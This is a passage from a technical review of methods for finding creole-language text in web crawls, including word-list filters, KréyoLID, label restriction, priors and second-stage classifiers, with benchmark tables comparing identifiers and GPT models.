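Word lists worked best when the mislabeled text was in a language very different from the target. They did not help with Bhojpuri and Swiss German, which have much larger relatives in Hindi and Standard German. English-based and French-based creoles are in the same position, and no method produced usable text in Guinea-Bissau Creole. For Nigerian Pidgin, Caswell and colleagues say that a hand-picked list of distinctive words looked promising in early experiments, but they give no figures.

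These filters take very little compute, and developers can make them stricter if they can accept losing more text. But they only remove text from a corpus. A Pidgin page labelled as English never reaches the Pidgin filter, so the filters reduce reverse errors but do not recover text lost to lexifier errors.

### Larger models trained on web text

The larger model in the table is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in today's language models. Caswell and colleagues trained it on the labelled sentences and also on their noisy crawl text, using a second task that needs no correct labels.

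A transformer was also trained on the labelled sentences alone, to separate the effect of the crawl text from that of a larger network. On clean test data, its false positive rate was 21% lower than the original n-gram identifier's. With the crawl text added, the reduction was 37%, and a version covering 624 languages reached 43%.

The model still failed to reject English sentences that people had decorated with Cherokee letters, which is why the word lists did so much better on Cherokee. Caswell and colleagues therefore combined the methods for their final corpus, applying a loose vocabulary filter first and then the transformer. This produced at least 100,000 fairly clean sentences in each of more than 500 languages.

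Transformers are slow, which matters when the input is a whole web crawl. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues timed AfroLID, a transformer, at 66 texts per second on a laptop processor, compared with 3,127 for GlotLID and 43,735 for CLD2. AfroLID would run much faster on a graphics processor, but that would be more expensive.

### Searching for one creole at a time

Dent and colleagues' six-step method, KréyoLID, uses lists of distinctive words to search for creole text directly, without first running a language identifier on every page. They argue that almost every page in a crawl is irrelevant to someone building a Mauritian Creole corpus, so working out whether a page is in Polish or Korean wastes effort.

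1. Split the page into words at the spaces and keep one copy of each word.
2. Count how many of these words are on the creole's list of distinctive words.
3. Discard the page if the count is below a threshold, normally five.
4. Discard it if it contains two or more of five words typical of pornographic sites. Machine-translated pornography was one of the main sources of noise.
5. Sort the remaining pages by their counts, highest first.
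6. Score each line by its number of distinctive words divided by its length, so that a long line containing a few of them by accident ranks low.

The five most distinctive words on the Haitian Creole list are "pou", "fè", "moun", "yon" and "mwen". The first sentence of the Universal Declaration in Haitian Creole, which begins "Tout moun fèt lib, egal ego pou diyite", contains "moun" and "pou". The French version contains neither. All five words come from French, but their Haitian Creole spelling makes them easy to distinguish from their French sources.

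The threshold controls the balance between missed creole text and unwanted French. Dent and colleagues measured this tradeoff on their mixture of 200 French Guianese Creole articles and 9,800 French ones.

| Distinctive words required | Creole articles found | French articles wrongly kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 197 (98.5%) | 1,068 |
| 3 | 176 (88%) | 38 |
| 5 | 158 (79%) | 4 |
| 10 | 118 (59%) | 0 |
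| 15 | 44 (22%) | 0 |

GlotLID found 91% of the creole articles and made no mistakes on the French ones, so it is the better tool for a small collection, at least if the collection resembles the Wikipedia text in its training data. KréyoLID was almost 250 times as fast, taking 0.46 seconds for the 10,000 articles while GlotLID took 114 seconds. Searching for three creoles at once added only 0.05 seconds to KréyoLID's time.

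On a full Common Crawl snapshot, the first pass took between 2 and 4.5 hours on 288 processors. GlotLID's developers had estimated 340 hours for a similar snapshot. Copying the snapshot from the United States to Europe took 19 hours and decompressing it took another 8, so identification was no longer the slowest step.

The false positive rate of about 0.04% is still too high for a finished corpus. In a crawl with 100 million French pages, about 41,000 would get through, probably far more than there are pages in French Guianese Creole. Ranking pages by count helps, because those with the highest counts were reliably in the right creole or a close relative. Pages with middling counts included a lot of Catalan, Hindi in Latin letters, and English with erratic spacing. Dent and colleagues therefore ran a second pass for two creoles, removing pages that matched a sister creole's list better, pages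 that CLD2 had labelled as an unrelated language such as Swedish or Turkish, and pages from certain websites.

KréyoLID does not reject pages for containing French words, since that would exclude bilingual books. It can therefore find creole text inside a page that an ordinary identifier would label as French, and is one of the few remedies that can correct the mislabeling of a creole as its lexifier.

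Identifying Creole by matching text against a list of distinctive words depends heavily on spelling. A writer who spells Creole words in a French way uses fewer of the words on the list. Short texts are also a problem if the method requires five different words from the list, because a one-line post rarely contains that many.

Nigerian Pidgin has few words that are both distinctive and common. Its word list includes ordinary English words about crime and pop culture, which reflect the topics of the source texts more than the language. In a preliminary experiment, Dent and colleagues found that adding short phrases such as "no dey" improved the search, because the two words form a pattern that English lacks. They expect Jamaican Patois to need phrases too.

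### Fewer candidates and local priors

Someone who knows where a text comes from can often rule out most of the possible labels. Kargaran and colleagues measured how much this could help. In one test, they ran each identifier on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in every language of the collection and let it return any of its labels. In an easier version, they used only the languages that GlotLID and the other identifier shared, and allowed only those languages as answers.

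| Identifier | F1, any label allowed | F1, shared languages only |
|---|---|---|
| CLD3 | 0.544 | 0.922 |
| lid.176 | 0.566 | 0.739 |
| OpenLID | 0.645 | 0.881 |

The gains are large, but they combine two changes, since the easier test also leaves out every text in a language the model doesn't cover. Kargaran and colleagues consider this test unrealistic for cleaning a web crawl, which may contain text in any language. It is more realistic for a folder of text messages from Haiti.

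When Dent and colleagues restricted GlotLID to French, French Guianese Creole and English on the KréyoLID benchmark, it found all 200 creole articles, and its running time fell from 114 seconds to 21. But the benchmark contains only French and French Guianese Creole, so the restriction could do no harm there. On a mixed crawl, the same identifier would have to give a Haitian Creole page one of its three labels, probably French Guianese Creole. Restricting the labels therefore leaves some languages without a label, which GlotLID's long label set was meant to avoid. Dent and colleagues also warned in 2026 that it can make an identifier unstable.

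A gentler approach changes the prior probabilities without ruling out any language. In the invented example from the discussion of training data, a text fits a rare language 100 times better than English, but English comes out 4,000 times more likely because its prior is so much higher. Suppose the text comes from a place where 90% of posts are in English and 2% are in the rare language. Using those shares as the priors and leaving the fit scores unchanged gives 0.90 × 0.0001 = 0.00009 for English and 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 for the rare language, which is now about twice as likely.

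Dunn and Edwards-Brown applied a version of this idea in 2024 by building separate identifiers for different regions. Each covers the languages expected in its region as well as major international languages. Including the international languages avoids the problem AfroLID had on Twitter because it had no English label.

Location is an imprecise guide to language, so a national prior would help little with Haitian Creole speakers in Florida or Louisiana Creole learners in a worldwide chat group. A prior estimated from an existing identifier's counts would also reproduce that identifier's errors. More specific clues, such as the group in which someone posts, would help more but intrude further on privacy.

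### Correcting an identifier and training languages separately

Developers can sometimes improve an existing identifier by adding a second stage. *LIMIT* (Agarwal, Alam and Anastasopoulos, 2023) started from Franc, which had the highest average F1 of five identifiers on the paper's collection of children's stories in more than 350 languages. That F1 was only 0.18 because Franc did not support most of the languages.

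One method runs the language identifier Franc on a sample of the stories, records which languages it confuses with each other, and sorts those languages into nine groups. It then trains a small fastText classifier for each group. When Franc returns a label in one of these groups, that group's classifier makes the final choice. The error rate fell from 0.71 to 0.32 on the stories and from 0.23 to 0.14 on FLORES-200, a collection of Wikimedia sentences translated into about 200 languages.

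The method groups languages that the identifier confuses, whether or not they are related. For example, whenever the first stage returns English, a second classifier could decide between English and Nigerian Pidgin. The method can also handle a creole that the first stage keeps labelling as Tagalog. Agarwal and colleagues point out that it also works on commercial identifiers whose inner workings are secret, since it needs only their output.

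The second-stage classifier needs a labelled sample of the creole and can correct only the confusions that appear in that sample. When the creole is rare, the classifier's output can also be mostly English. If one in 100,000 pages labelled as English is really in Pidgin, and the classifier wrongly moves 0.1% of the English pages to the Pidgin corpus, only about 1% of that corpus will be in Pidgin.

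UniLID, from the 2026 paper *What Language is This?*, has a separate word-piece model for each language, so developers can add a language by training one new model, without retraining the others.

UniLID's design could suit creoles that differ from their lexifier in a few very distinctive words. Suppose a Pidgin post consists of "wetin" and nine words that are equally common in Pidgin and English. If "wetin" is 10,000 times as common in Pidgin, UniLID rates the whole post 10,000 times as probable in Pidgin, because it multiplies the probabilities of the pieces. fastText averages the pieces, so each extra English-looking word weakens the effect of "wetin". But UniLID's errors tended to go to labels with little training text, so it may mislabel less creole text as the lexifier but more lexifier text as the creole. Whether this would be an overall improvement for creoles remains to be tested.

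### How well identifiers perform now

In 2026, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues made the broadest recent comparison of language identifiers, with CommonLID. They ran eight identifiers on their own test set and on five other collections, including Bible translations, social media posts and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Their test set has 373,230 lines of web text in 109 language varieties, labelled by more than 80 volunteers.

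The table gives their results, with all the collections combined, for the 76 languages that all the identifiers except AfroLID cover. The CommonLID column averages over the languages each identifier covers, so its figures are not strictly comparable. FUN-LangID is a Google identifier that recognises about 1,600 languages by common strings of characters.

| Identifier | F1, 76 shared languages | False positive rate | F1 on CommonLID (languages covered) | Texts per second |
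|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 91.6 | 0.1% | 68.6 (96) | 3,127 |
| CLD2 | 84.7 | 0.2% | 79.3 (68) | 43,735 |
| OpenLID, version 2 | 78.5 | 0.5% | 68.0 (76) | 13,123 |
| FUN-LangID | 77.9 | 0.2% | 57.8 (86) | 7,237 |
| Facebook's 218-language model | 77.7 | 0.5% | 72.6 (74) | 10,867 |
| Franc | 77.1 | 0.4% | 61.3 (70) | 520 |
| CLD3 | 61.6 | 1.4% | 66.2 (55) | 2,026 |
| AfroLID | not included | not included | 43.5 (23) | 66 |

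No identifier had an F1 above 75% on all six collections, even when scored only on the languages it covers. CLD2 came closest, with a low of 73.8% on Bible text. It dates from 2013 and is by far the fastest, but Haitian Creole is the only creole in its standard label set. GlotLID was the most accurate overall, with an F1 that ranged from 68.6% on CommonLID to 96.5% on FLORES+, an expanded version of FLORES-200.

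These averages are weak evidence of performance on creoles. CommonLID has 603 lines under the Saint Lucia code for Lesser Antillean Creole, 401 in Réunion Creole, 111 in French Guianese Creole, 24 under the Guadeloupe code and two in Nigerian Pidgin. These 1,141 lines make up 0.3% of the test set. CommonLID has no Haitian Creole lines, and the two Pidgin lines average about 20 characters.

Ortiz Suarez and colleagues also asked four OpenAI language models to identify about 15,000 of the test texts, without examples or tuned prompts. The table gives F1 for each group of languages.

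| System | 1,351 languages | African languages | 76 shared languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 90.0 | 90.6 | 93.5 |
| GPT-5 | 70.3 | 66.6 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 57.3 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 60.4 | 55.1 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48.5 | 43.6 | 81.0 |

GPT-5 was almost as good as GlotLID on the 76 shared languages but 24 points behind on the African languages. GlotLID had an advantage here because much of the test text for smaller languages comes from the Bible, which GlotLID was also trained on for those languages. The gap might be smaller with informal text.

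GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o by more than 9 points on the African languages, and newer models may well have narrowed the gap further. A language model can also name any language its training data mentions, including those, such as Louisiana Creole, that no leading identifier has a label for. This test could not measure that ability because it used only languages that GlotLID covers.

Language models use vastly more computing power than GlotLID, which makes them hard to run on whole web corpora. They would be more practical for rechecking a few thousand doubtful pages, such as those in the middle of KréyoLID's ranking. A platform could also use them to check posts before translating them. Either use would first need a test on creole text that speakers have labelled.

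### The remedies compared

The table below shows how each method affects lexifier errors, unrelated European labels and reverse errors. Where no study has tested a method on creoles, the entry is a judgement based on how the method works.

| Method | Lexifier errors | Unrelated European labels | Reverse errors | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More labels | Fewer, if the creole gets a label | Fewer | Can increase | Needs text in every language, mostly religious for small ones |
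| Cleaner training text | Probably fewer | Fewer | Probably fewer | Many hours of reading, and little gain for the smallest languages |
| Confidence cut-off | Little effect | Fewer | Fewer | Discards some correctly labelled text |
| "Not a language" label | No effect | Little effect | Fewer from code and other noise | May reject informal writing |
| Agreement between two identifiers | Fewer, but the text is lost | Fewer, but the text is lost | Fewer | Can empty a small language's corpus |
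| Word-list filter | No effect | No effect | Fewer, except from close relatives | A list for each language |
| Transformer trained on web text | Probably fewer | Probably fewer | Fewer | Slow, and did not help Guinea-Bissau Creole |
| KréyoLID search | Recovers lost text | Recovers lost text | Few after a second pass | Weak on short texts, French-like spelling and Nigerian Pidgin |
| Restricted labels | Fewer | None, if the list omits them | More, if other languages are present | Someone must know the likely languages |
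| Local priors | Fewer | Fewer | Can increase | Needs location or other personal data |
| Second-stage classifiers (LIMIT) | Fewer | Fewer | Can increase | Labelled text for each confused group |
| Separate model per language (UniLID) | Possibly fewer | Unknown | Can increase | Favours labels with little training text |
| General language model | Possibly fewer | Probably fewer | Unknown | Too expensive for a whole crawl |
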